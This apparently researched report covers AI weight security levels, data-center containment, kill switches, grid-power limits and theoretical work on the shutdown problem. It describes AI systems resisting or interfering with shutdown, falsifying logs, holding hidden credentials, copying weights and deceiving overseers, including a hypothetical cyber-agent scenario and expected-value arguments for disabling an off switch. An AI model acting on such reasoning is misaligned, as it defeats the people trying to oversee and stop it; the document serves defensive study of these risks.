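| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or not aiming at this target in particular |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and up to $1 billion. The levels resemble the safety integrity levels used in chemical plants, but they are defined by the attacker and don't specify a failure rate. The definitions are also cautious, since an SL4 system need only be "likely" to stop its attackers and an SL5 system requires only a plausible claim that it can.

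Companies do not usually disclose their security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading ones at roughly SL3, which would not stop a determined state. It credits Anthropic with some steps toward SL4. Anthropic limits which programs can run on its systems and how fast data can leave them, but it enforces the limit on data through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware. Anthropic has also had more ordinary lapses, including one in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached its restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

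Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but it uses a different scale. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but since May 2025 Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, so ASL-3 appears to be weaker on this point. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it recommended SL4 for the whole industry but listed this separately from what it would do alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company should at least be trying very hard to meet the standard it wants for everyone.

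Nobody can certify a company at SL5 yet, because the standard is still a first draft. The agenda of a workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists talks on this draft, a separate RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data center security. NIST published its own draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that July. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5, the top level, within six months of deciding to. Some of the delay is unavoidable because the SL5 draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even from someone who tampers with the hardware. Current commercial chips are not built to do this, and chip makers need years to add such features.

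### Fail-safes built into the data center

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes that a dangerous model may get through the other barriers, and proposes a data center with built-in means of stopping it. The design has six levels of isolation. At the first three, staff restrict or block what the model can send and receive while the machines stay on, and the other three are physical.

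| Level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The processors lose power, and a mechanism disconnects the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The same, but the mechanism damages the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the computers, cables and cooling equipment | Rebuild |

Seven administrators control the system. Any three of them can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. A model would therefore have to win over five of the seven either to get its restrictions lifted or to prevent the administrators from tightening them. If it had a 10 percent chance of deceiving each administrator, and these chances were independent, it would deceive at least five about 1 time in 5,700. The chances probably would not be independent, since one false report could mislead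 all seven. Giving the administrators separate sources of information might therefore help more than adding an eighth administrator.

The machines and the administrators' console also exchange a regular signal, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving it. This mechanism is a fail-safe because a crashed console or a severed line leads to a shutdown. It will also cause some unnecessary shutdowns, which could tempt staff to bypass it, as false alarms do in chemical plants.

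The offline level is the easiest to justify. Staff can test it on a schedule and undo it afterwards, and it does not depend on a power company or anyone else outside. The case for destroying equipment is weaker. Engineers could test the pumps and valves of a flooding system, but they could hardly flood a working data center to check that flooding stops everything. A built-in means of destruction would also be an attractive target for a hostile state, and sabotage by states is one of the threats the SL5 draft is meant to counter. Destroying one building also would not affect a copy of the system in another. Destruction might still make sense if disconnection had failed, or if the people in charge feared that someone would reconnect the cables.

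Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is speculative, since the systems it is meant for did not exist when they wrote it. They want the law to require this kind of containment for the riskiest models, with inspectors visiting in person to check that the cable and destruction mechanisms still work and that nobody has added hardware. They model these visits partly on nuclear weapons treaties. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, saw the paper as an answer to the problem that AI safety policies often have no technical means of enforcement.

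### What isolation costs

Strict isolation is most practical during training, testing and internal use, when there are no customers to cut off. Much of the danger also arises at those stages, as the Hugging Face breach showed. An obvious candidate for isolation is Anthropic's internal Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. But an air gap would slow or prevent much of the work that Anthropic's staff do with it.

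A company can't always separate its internal models from its public ones, either. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 widely and restricts access to Claude Mythos 5, but the two have the same weights and differ in their filters. Locking the Mythos weights in an enclave would protect little, because the servers that run Fable would hold the same weights.

Isolation slows research. The SL5 draft bars researchers from writing and running code interactively on the machines that hold the weights. A company that trains one model across several sites would have to carry most of the data between enclaves on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make such training infeasible. Much milder measures already cause delays. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes pausing its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while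 it built a new monitor. Most of that training has restarted, but some is still waiting for manual review or an updated monitor.

The financial cost is harder to estimate. Mickens and colleagues accept that their design would make a model more expensive to run, and suggest that the law reduce the liability of companies that adopt it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that no company can meet the threat from states on its own, and that governments should pay for protections a company cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for security firms that would gain from such spending, as the paper discloses. The argument is still sound, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the United States to treat reaching SL5 as a national project.

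Isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company is doing. Internal models already get little or no outside scrutiny, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. At a site built to the SL5 draft, an evaluator from METR or Apollo Research would need either the company's highest clearance or an escort and a log of everything they did. The company would then be vetting the people who evaluate it. Government clearance for evaluators would avoid this and might also improve security, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its own staff well enough to stop spies.

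### People still act on the output

A perfectly sealed AI system would be useless, so every practical design lets out some output that people act on. If they wrongly believe a dangerous output is safe, physical barriers won't prevent the harm. A similar failure occurred in Beijing in 2004, when researchers took SARS virus out of a high-containment laboratory in the mistaken belief that it had been inactivated.

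The SL5 draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. The output leaving the enclave would then include code, experimental results and designs for the next model, and a misaligned model could sabotage that work without escaping. Some kinds of output are safer to review than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof whatever the motives of the system that wrote it, but nobody can check strategic advice that way. The draft suggests letting out only high-level plans for experiments and having weaker models carry them out. That reduces the amount of data leaving the enclave, but someone still has to judge whether the plan is a good idea.

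Human review requires a far lower limit on outgoing data than protecting the weights does. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bytes a second, so at 100 kilobytes a second, 4,000 people would have to read without a break to keep up. For ten people to keep up, the limit would have to be 250 bytes a second. Sending out the terabyte of weights would then take about 127 years, but everyone using the model would have to share about 40 words a second.

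## How would an emergency shutdown work in practice?

If a model gets past its barriers, or never had any, someone has to stop it while it is running. How hard that is depends mostly on where it is running and who owns the machines. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users within about a day, but nobody has a reliable way to stop a system that has spread to computers around the world. Preparation probably helps most in cases between these two, when the system is on known machines that belong to someone else.

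### Switches at every level

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort kill switches by the part of an AI system they act on. Each kind can be used on a small or large scale. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table below applies this scheme to the main places where someone could stop an agent.

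| Level | Who controls the switch | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or a company that offers the agent | End one session | Block a customer's whole account |
| The agent's passwords and tools | The business using the agent, and the services it logs in to | Revoke one password | Revoke all of them |
| Model | The developer | Restrict one model for some users | Withdraw it from everyone |
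| Network | Internet providers, cloud companies, data center operators | Block one address | Disconnect a building |
| Chips and servers | The data center operator or cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building |
| Grid electricity | The utility or grid operator | Disconnect one site | Disconnect an area |

Software switches near the top of the table are already on the market. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that the agent needs for its task.

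A broad shutdown harms more bystanders, but a narrow one requires more knowledge, such as which account to block. The June withdrawal was broad across customers but narrow across models. The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By the next evening the company had shut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. A model can therefore be shut off quickly even when its developer disagrees, as long as the developer controls the service and obeys the order.

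### Six steps, each with a way to fail

A developer may be unable or unwilling to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the possible responses as a ladder, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company deploying the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
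| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials, voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | The system holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
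| 5 | Compel companies to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers, exchange points, the data center operator | Many private companies must act, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches computers abroad |

Some of these weaknesses have already appeared in tests. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past one of its monitors, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially, so everyday misbehavior may be easier to spot. On the second rung, Colgan and colleagues say that agents in tests have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

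The six rungs are not six independent chances to stop a system, because the same agent could deceive the staff who watch it, falsify the monitoring data and compromise the computers that would carry the shutdown order. Engineers who work on reactors and chemical plants would call the agent a common cause of failure. Colgan and colleagues go further and argue that a hostile system would try to cause several failures at once.

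### How an order reaches a leased server

The Brown paper includes a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model to run privately and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space for their computing. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments from them presented as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent is feeding it false logs.

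Once someone outside the firm notices, an official would probably call the firm first to get the agent stopped. The firm could revoke the credentials it knows about, but the agent has created others under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The official might then call the developer. The developer's license restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. The developer would also lack that control if the firm had downloaded an openly published model.

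The request therefore reaches the data center operator, which can switch off the firm's machines and leave the other tenants running. This is the most promising step in the scenario, provided the operator has accurate records of who leases which machines. But the operator may not want to cut off a paying customer because an official it has never met asks it to, and a court would need time to compel it.

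If the operator refuses or doesn't answer, the official has to persuade or compel every company that connects the building to the internet. Last, the official calls the electricity utility, which would probably have to cut power to the whole building, including tenants with no connection to the agent. US law provides no fast way to order that, and the process could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026).

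The scenario is invented, and its details make the early steps fail one after another. But companies do rent servers and lose track of passwords, so the setup isn't very unusual, and the AI system doesn't need extraordinary intelligence. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against this kind of moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They expect officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside in a true national emergency.

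### Finding every copy

The machines may be much harder to identify than in this scenario. A site big enough to train a frontier model is difficult to hide, but running one takes far fewer chips. A model whose weights occupy one terabyte would fit on a single server with eight chips that hold 200 gigabytes each. Such a server draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts. Draft US grid rules would require registration only from the owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 megawatts, more than 3,000 times the power of that server.

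One server can run only a small fraction of the agents that a large data center can, so a system reduced to a single machine would be much less dangerous, but it would still have a complete copy of the weights. If the authorities have an independent 95 percent chance of shutting down each site in time, they would stop every copy about 60 percent of the time with ten sites and about 8 percent of the time with 50.

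Copying can also be faster than any legal process. At one gigabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes to send. An agent can copy the weights only if it has access to the file, and many agents don't, because they use the model only through a developer's service. For agents that do have access, strict limits on outgoing data slow the copying and leave more time for a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

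Officials would also need to work out whose system it was. In a RAND exercise, a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* reports that correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response.

### Data centers that keep running without the grid

Even when officials know which building to shut down, cutting its grid supply may not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes these backup systems in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Batteries take over instantly when the grid voltage drops, and in a longer outage they supply power until a generator starts.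 Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries while a diesel engine starts.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a failed part on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six brief faults within 82 seconds. Nearby data centers moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to backup power. Their own controls made the switch, and the utility had not disconnected any of them. In many cases, the controls were set to switch to backup after about three disturbances in a minute. The data centers then stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand, and about 1,260 megawatts did not return to the grid for hours.

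A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a conductor came loose on another line in northern Virginia. Data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, according to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), written for PJM, the regional grid operator. That was nearly 4 percent of the electricity PJM was supplying at the time, and the largest such transfer it had seen. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Another 1,800 megawatts had dropped off the grid in February 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

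PJM brought the grid back within its control limits in about nine minutes, so suddenly disconnecting one large site need not endanger other customers' supply. But someone at the data center would also have to stop the generators or wait for their fuel to run out, which could take a long time. When the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on backup diesel, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

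Cutting grid power would do even less at a site that generates most of its own electricity. Axios cites a count of 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Some may never open, and in July New Mexico's top land official rejected the gas pipeline meant to supply one of the largest.

### Chips that need permission to run

A switch inside the chip would avoid the generator problem and part of the search. Mark Nitzberg described one candidate to Hall, a keep-alive signal in which each chip must receive an authorised message every minute. The chip would need to check that the message is genuine, usually through a cryptographic signature, and each message would need a time or serial number so that nobody could replay an old one. To stop every chip, the authority would stop sending the messages. A chip moved to a hidden site would stop too, because it would still need the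 signal. Stopping only the dangerous chips would be harder, since the authority would have to know which ones they are.

Chips that stop whenever a message fails to arrive will sometimes stop unnecessarily. If 100,000 chips each need a message every minute, the authority has to deliver 144 million a day. If one message in a million goes missing, 144 chips stop each day, and the loss of one chip can interrupt a whole training run. Engineers could have each chip stop only after missing three messages in a row. That would nearly eliminate stops caused by unrelated message losses and delay a real shutdown by only two minutes. It would not help if a fault at the authority's end blocked every message at once.

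An operating license works on the same principle but lasts longer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed chips that would need a valid license to work. As an early step, it suggested updating the built-in software of exported chips and linking each license to the terms of the export permit. The main aim was to keep chips from reaching buyers the US government had not approved. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scheme, offline licensing.

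The length of a license determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip by refusing to renew it. With a 30-day license, the chip keeps running for an average of 15 days after the authority decides not to renew. That may be fast enough to deal with a smuggler, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is attacking hospitals. A license short enough for emergencies would have the same problem with false stops as a keep-alive signal.

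Parts of this technology exist, but nobody has assembled them into an emergency switch for the world's AI chips. Nvidia's training chips already contained secure cryptographic modules in January 2024, according to an article hosted by CNAS (2024). In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) described their own design, in which a separate processor checks what the AI chip is doing, as a proposed technology. In September 2026, Axios reported that existing versions of operating licenses would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and Nitzberg told Hall that an AI kill switch was "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Even if manufacturers added a switch to every new chip, older chips without one would remain in use.

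A universal switch would be dangerous. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that it could attract hackers or let repressive governments shut down projects they dislike. An attacker who blocked the signal could stop hospitals and banks along with everyone else, and one who stole the signing key could keep dangerous chips running. How much protection the chip needs depends on who is trying to defeat it. CNAS distinguishes settings in which the chip's owner cooperates, cheats in secret or defies the rules openly. Protecting the switch is easier when a data center's operator wants it to work than when a smuggler with a laboratory is trying to disable it.

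The commercial objection is that customers may not buy a chip that somebody else can turn off. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro (2024) argued that such features would impose considerable costs on American chip makers and make their products less competitive. He also expected users to worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing.

That worry looks better founded since June 2026, when the order to Anthropic cut off British users without warning, which NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* criticized. Lawfare describes dependence on American technology as a major concern behind Europe's push for digital sovereignty. The June order needed no special chips because Anthropic ran the service. A chip license would extend the same power to machines that foreigners own and run themselves. Several governments could share the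 authority to renew licenses, but if all of them had to agree, any one could stop all the chips. Majority approval would be safer, though harder to obtain quickly.

### Stopping a system that has spread worldwide

Almost none of these switches would stop a system with copies in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government.

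The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which the United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space to induce high voltages in electronics on the ground. At its peak strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts across a wire one centimeter long, which could destroy small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce that to about 50 volts. Large data centers may be well shielded in this way, so the pulse might do more damage to the power grid than to the AI's computers.

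One detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that they were not the target, even though the warheads would destroy their infrastructure.

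Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but it would still disrupt essential services everywhere. The United States could try to corrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, disable the directory that turns web names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchange points. The internet's redundancy would hinder all three methods. iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of Vermeer's paper, reports more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables. Even without the directory, computers that already know each other's addresses could still communicate. An isolated copy of the AI would also keep running on its own machines.

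Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and destroy it. Both ideas are speculative, and either kind of program could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable or effective, which makes prevention far more important. His paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, so this conclusion is consistent with his remark to Hall that a local cutoff is "technically trivial". He told Hall that a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. A local switch is therefore best used early, before copies of the AI exist elsewhere.

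### What a shutdown plan needs

To act early, a company needs a current inventory of where every copy of its weights is, which machines can run them, which credentials its agents hold and which networks those agents can reach. For each machine, the inventory should name the organisation that controls the power and the network connection. A data center operator needs its own list of which racks each tenant uses and which batteries and generators feed them. In the Brown scenario, an accurate list could let the operator switch off one tenant within minutes of deciding to. The list has to come from records the agent can't edit, because an agent that falsifies logs could also remove itself from the inventory.

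The plan also has to name someone with the authority to stop a system at every hour of the day, and a deputy in case that person is unreachable. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is hopeless without policies settled in advance, and Nitzberg noted that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A default action helps in that situation. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders should pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The named people also need a way to reach each other, the data center and the network provider without using the suspect systems, such as a separate phone line and a printed list of numbers.

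A shutdown plan needs regular tests, just as a chemical plant's emergency valves do. A discussion exercise like RAND's can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't show whether a breaker will open or whether a generator will start when it shouldn't. Staff could test the equipment by switching off a few racks at a time, without warning the people on call, and recording how long each step takes. The tests should include the slow steps, such as waking a manager and reaching a supplier.

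Feldgoise and colleagues add that whoever orders a shutdown has to check that it worked. After a power cut, the utility's meter would read zero whether the computers had stopped or switched to diesel generators. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way. A better check is to measure the current at the servers and watch for the system's activity elsewhere on the internet.

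Finally, users need a fallback. After the June order, Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, but a hospital that relies on one AI system for scheduling or records would need another supplier or a manual procedure that staff have practised. Fallback services also make leaders more willing to stop a model. In the earlier example, a halt costing $50 million was worthwhile for society if the chance of danger was at least 1 percent. If fallback services reduce the cost to $10 million, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent. A fallback works only if it doesn't share the fault. A second model on the same servers would go down with the first, and one trained in the same way might have to be stopped for the same reason.

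## Does an off switch work on a system that has reasons to avoid it?

Even a well-rehearsed shutdown plan assumes that the system does nothing to defeat it. That is a safe assumption for most software. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that almost certainly has no information about people's ability to turn it off and no means of stopping them. Whether MuZero shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. If an agent can send messages, copy itself to other servers or block access to its power supply, the outcome also depends on the agent's goals.

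### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

The best-known argument that such an agent would resist being switched off comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A machine that has been given an objective and is good at predicting the consequences of its actions will predict that it fails if someone switches it off too early, so staying on becomes a step toward the objective. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is "dead". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has objected that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that no instinct is necessary, because survival is useful for nearly any task.

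Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing a task and nothing for failing, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected score is 95 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch, minus any points it loses by tampering. A system that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch if that loss is less than five points. In models of this kind, a system "prefers" whichever option has the higher expected score, which doesn't imply that it has feelings. The system has a reason to resist shutdown, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, if tampering is difficult or likely to provoke a shutdown, the loss may be more than five points, and the system then leaves the switch alone.

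The argument also needs several premises. The system has to plan toward objectives, at least roughly, and Neth (2025) acknowledges in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. The system has to know about the switch and be able to influence it or the people who control it. Running longer has to help the system meet its objective, and a robot told to fetch coffee gains nothing from staying on once it has delivered the coffee. Finally, the objective has to leave out people's wish to turn the system off, or give it too little weight. Russell (2022) defends this last premise in *If We Succeed*, arguing that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that works in the real world.

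In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that that premise needs much more support. A system may have many goals, and respecting people's wishes could matter more to it than staying on. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when asked. An existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, would also ruin many of the goals a system might have, so the claim that a system would resist shutdown to keep causing one needs further argument. Thorstad is right that the usual argument skips this step. But an emergency switch also has to work in lesser disasters, such as an attack on hospitals, which need not interfere with the system's other goals.

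In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes. The most comprehensive study involved no significant harm, and after testers told the models to comply, the interference persisted mainly in one of 13. When other researchers explained the request more fully, all three models they tested stopped interfering. This is encouraging, but a person in an emergency may not have time to give a full explanation.

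### The off-switch game

If a system resists being switched off because it is certain of a fixed objective, making it uncertain might prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) explores this idea in a simple model. The system aims to do what is valuable to the person overseeing it, but it is not sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person; propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the system off; or switch itself off.

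Suppose the system gives an action a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs 20 percent of the time | (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) + (0.4 × 0.2 × −20) | 3.2 |

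Waiting is best because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good. If someone who knows what she wants switches the system off, the action was probably bad, and a system whose goal is to help her does better by stopping. If a coin toss decided instead, waiting would be worth −1, and the system would do better to switch itself off.

Now suppose the system is certain that the action is worth +10. Waiting for a person who errs 20 percent of the time is then worth only 8, because she will wrongly stop a good action one time in five, so the system does better by bypassing her. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the system is more than about 89 percent sure that the action is good. The threshold rises to about 97 percent if she errs 5 percent of the time, and to 99.5 percent if she errs 1 percent of the time. Training the people who hold the switch therefore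 makes the system less likely to avoid it, provided the system's estimate of their error rate is accurate.

A system is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger comes from a system that is certain and wrong. If the true chances are 60 and 40 percent but the system is sure of success, it will act, and people will get an average payoff of −2 instead of 3.2. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

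Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible about what people want, either, because such a system cannot pick out actions worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of possible actions, and a general-purpose agent has many.

The result also depends on what the system and the person each know. Neth points out that a system might misunderstand the person's answer. In the example above, a 20 percent chance of confusing yes with no has the same effect as a person who errs 20 percent of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even when the person is perfectly rational, a system can have a reason to disable its switch if each can see only part of the situation. For example, a system that has seen proof that a strange-looking command is harmless can expect a sensible person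 who hasn't seen it to stop the system by mistake. Such differences in knowledge will be common, since people use agents largely to read and do more than they could themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a system with another way to learn what people want might disable the switch before learning this and deciding what to do.

The set-up's most important assumption is that the system is already trying to do what is good for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem in its own right. A system that pursues something else has no reason to consider the person's opinion, and the switch is only an obstacle to its goal, as in Russell's original argument.

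### Compensating a system for shutdown

A second approach leaves the system's goal alone and removes what the system would gain by avoiding shutdown. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Armstrong argued that this would not be enough, because the AI could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He wanted instead to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

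*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a version of this idea. The goal is a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does nothing to prevent or cause the press, builds only programs and machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. In the earlier example, finishing the task was worth 100 points and shutdown was worth nothing. If the designers award 100 points for shutting down after a press, both outcomes are worth the same, and the system gains nothing by disabling the button. The award has to be exact, because at 90 points the system would still have a small reason to prevent a press, and at 110 it would have a reason to provoke one, perhaps by behaving dangerously. The score the system can expect from its task also changes as it works, so the designers need a formula that keeps adjusting the award.

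Soares and colleagues found such a formula and proved that a system using it would not give up anything just to change the chance of a press. But the formula failed in other ways. Suppose the system writes the software for the machinery on a construction site. When someone pressed the shutdown button, the system would stop but its cranes would keep moving. Making the machines obey the button takes a little extra work, and the system has no reason to do it, because the compensation makes up for whatever goes wrong after a press.

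The formula can also reward a system for pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it is worth 5 on average. The system could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, so the compensation for a press would rise to 10 as well. The system would now expect 10 points either way, even though the odds of heads haven't changed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button.

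Even "shut down" is hard to define for a system in the middle of a job. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking down a half-finished building might require parts of the system to run for days. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes how to design a system that is stably indifferent to being corrected as an unsolved problem.

Thornley has since proved more general theorems, including one showing that the more weight an agent gives to the future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. An agent needs this patience to be useful on long tasks. Researchers building on this work have trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In a small grid game where agents can collect more coins by playing longer, such an agent chooses at random between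 a short and a long game, however many coins the long one offers.

### Systems that aim to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes a system whose only final goal is to be shut down, but which can't easily reach that goal. People might lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer the system access once it has done enough useful work. A system that can't break the code does the work. If it learns to break the code, it opens the safe and turns itself off, which also alerts people to its hacking ability.

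Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that a system that wants to be shut down could frighten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could make misbehavior lead to shutdown only slowly, for example by cutting the system's computing power until it barely runs and can't speed up the process. Training could also go wrong. A system rewarded for pressing a button might learn to value the pressing itself, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Or it might regard every copy of itself as part of itself and try to destroy them all, along with whatever else was nearby.

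In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer develops a similar design and asks what a proof of its safety would have to assume. People would have to anticipate every dangerous ability and make sure that each one also let the system reach the button. Abilities would have to grow without large jumps, so that a system able to reach the button came before one able to do serious harm. The system would have to press the button as soon as it could. Finally, people would have to stop building stronger systems once one had shut itself down. This last assumption is probably the least realistic, because a company whose product keeps turning itself off has a commercial reason to make the button harder to reach.

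### A circuit breaker does not need consent

No developer can rely on any of these designs yet, but a circuit breaker cuts the power regardless of the software's goals. In the off-switch game, a system that cannot reach or disable the breaker loses the option of acting without permission. The certain system then has to wait for approval, and its payoff is 8 instead of 10.

But that system still has a reason to influence the person. If it could make her approve every time, it would get 10 again, and a false log might achieve this as well as a true explanation. The uncertain system has a reason to inform her accurately, since that could raise its expected value from 3.2 to 6, while making her approve everything would lower it to −2. So even with the bypass blocked, a system that is overconfident, or that does not care what people want, still has a reason to deceive them.

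How useful the switch is to people depends on the judgment of whoever controls it. If misleading reports raise the person's error rate above about 43 percent, she would do better to leave the system off. If the reports are so convincing that she always approves, the result is −2, the same as if no switch existed. Conitzer notes that shutdown on human orders requires people who can judge when it is necessary and who will then act. Better information does more to help people judge than to make them act, since a company may lose more from a halt than from its own share of the harm.

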